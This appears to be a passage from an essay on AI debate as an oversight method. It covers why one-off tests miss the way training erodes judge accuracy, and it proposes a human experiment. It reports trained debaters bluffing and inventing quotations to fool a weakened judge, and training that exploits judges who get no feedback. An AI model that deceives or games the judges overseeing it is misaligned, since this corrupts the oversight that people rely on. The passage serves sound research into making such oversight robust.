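A management-style experiment could come closer to the conditions of AI debate training. Researchers could pay critics according to how often one reader rejects the plans they attack, and have each critic face the same reader dozens of times. Half of the readers would learn after each round whether they had been right. If critics start using tricks on the readers who get no feedback, and those readers become less accurate while the others do not, the danger comes from a fixed judge who gets no feedback and is not peculiar to AI. The experiment would be too short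 to reproduce the scale of AI training, but it would test the incentive with people as both critics and judges.

### Why a one-off test cannot settle the matter

Most AI debate experiments, like the management experiments, run each debate once and count correct verdicts. Wells and colleagues point out that such a test measures only how a protocol performs at the start of training. Suppose judges are right 85% of the time under one protocol and 80% under another, but training lowers the first figure to 60% and leaves the second unchanged. Anyone relying on a one-off test would choose the first protocol, which is the less accurate one after training.

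The best-of-*n* experiments selected the most successful of many sampled replies. This gives a better idea of where training will lead, but it finds only tactics that the model already uses occasionally. If a tactic appears once in 100,000 debates, a sample of 50 has a 0.05% chance of containing it. A training run of 51,200 debates has about a 40% chance, and a single success makes the model more likely to use the tactic again. Training can also reach tactics that the original model would almost never use, through many small changes.

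One-off tests can also underestimate how much debate helps. Rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judges in Elasky and colleagues' tests, but they helped when Kenton and colleagues trained debaters against a weakened judge, with its private reasoning turned off and its answers limited to fewer than fifty words. The critic began bluffing and invented quotations from the solution. Adding a rebuttal from the proposer made the judge more reliable and raised the proposer's accuracy nearly to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Rebuttals brought no advantage with the normal judge.

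The two kinds of test also measure different things. A one-off test measures judge accuracy, which matters when someone will act on the verdict. If the verdict serves only as a reward, the quality of the proposer's answers matters instead, and in the experiment by Wells and colleagues those answers improved while the judge became less accurate. A developer who trains a system through debate therefore needs to track both measures by regularly mixing in problems whose known answers don't affect the reward. Such problems are scarce in open-ended research and other tasks without clear answers, where oversight is most needed, and neither team has yet tested debate training on those tasks.
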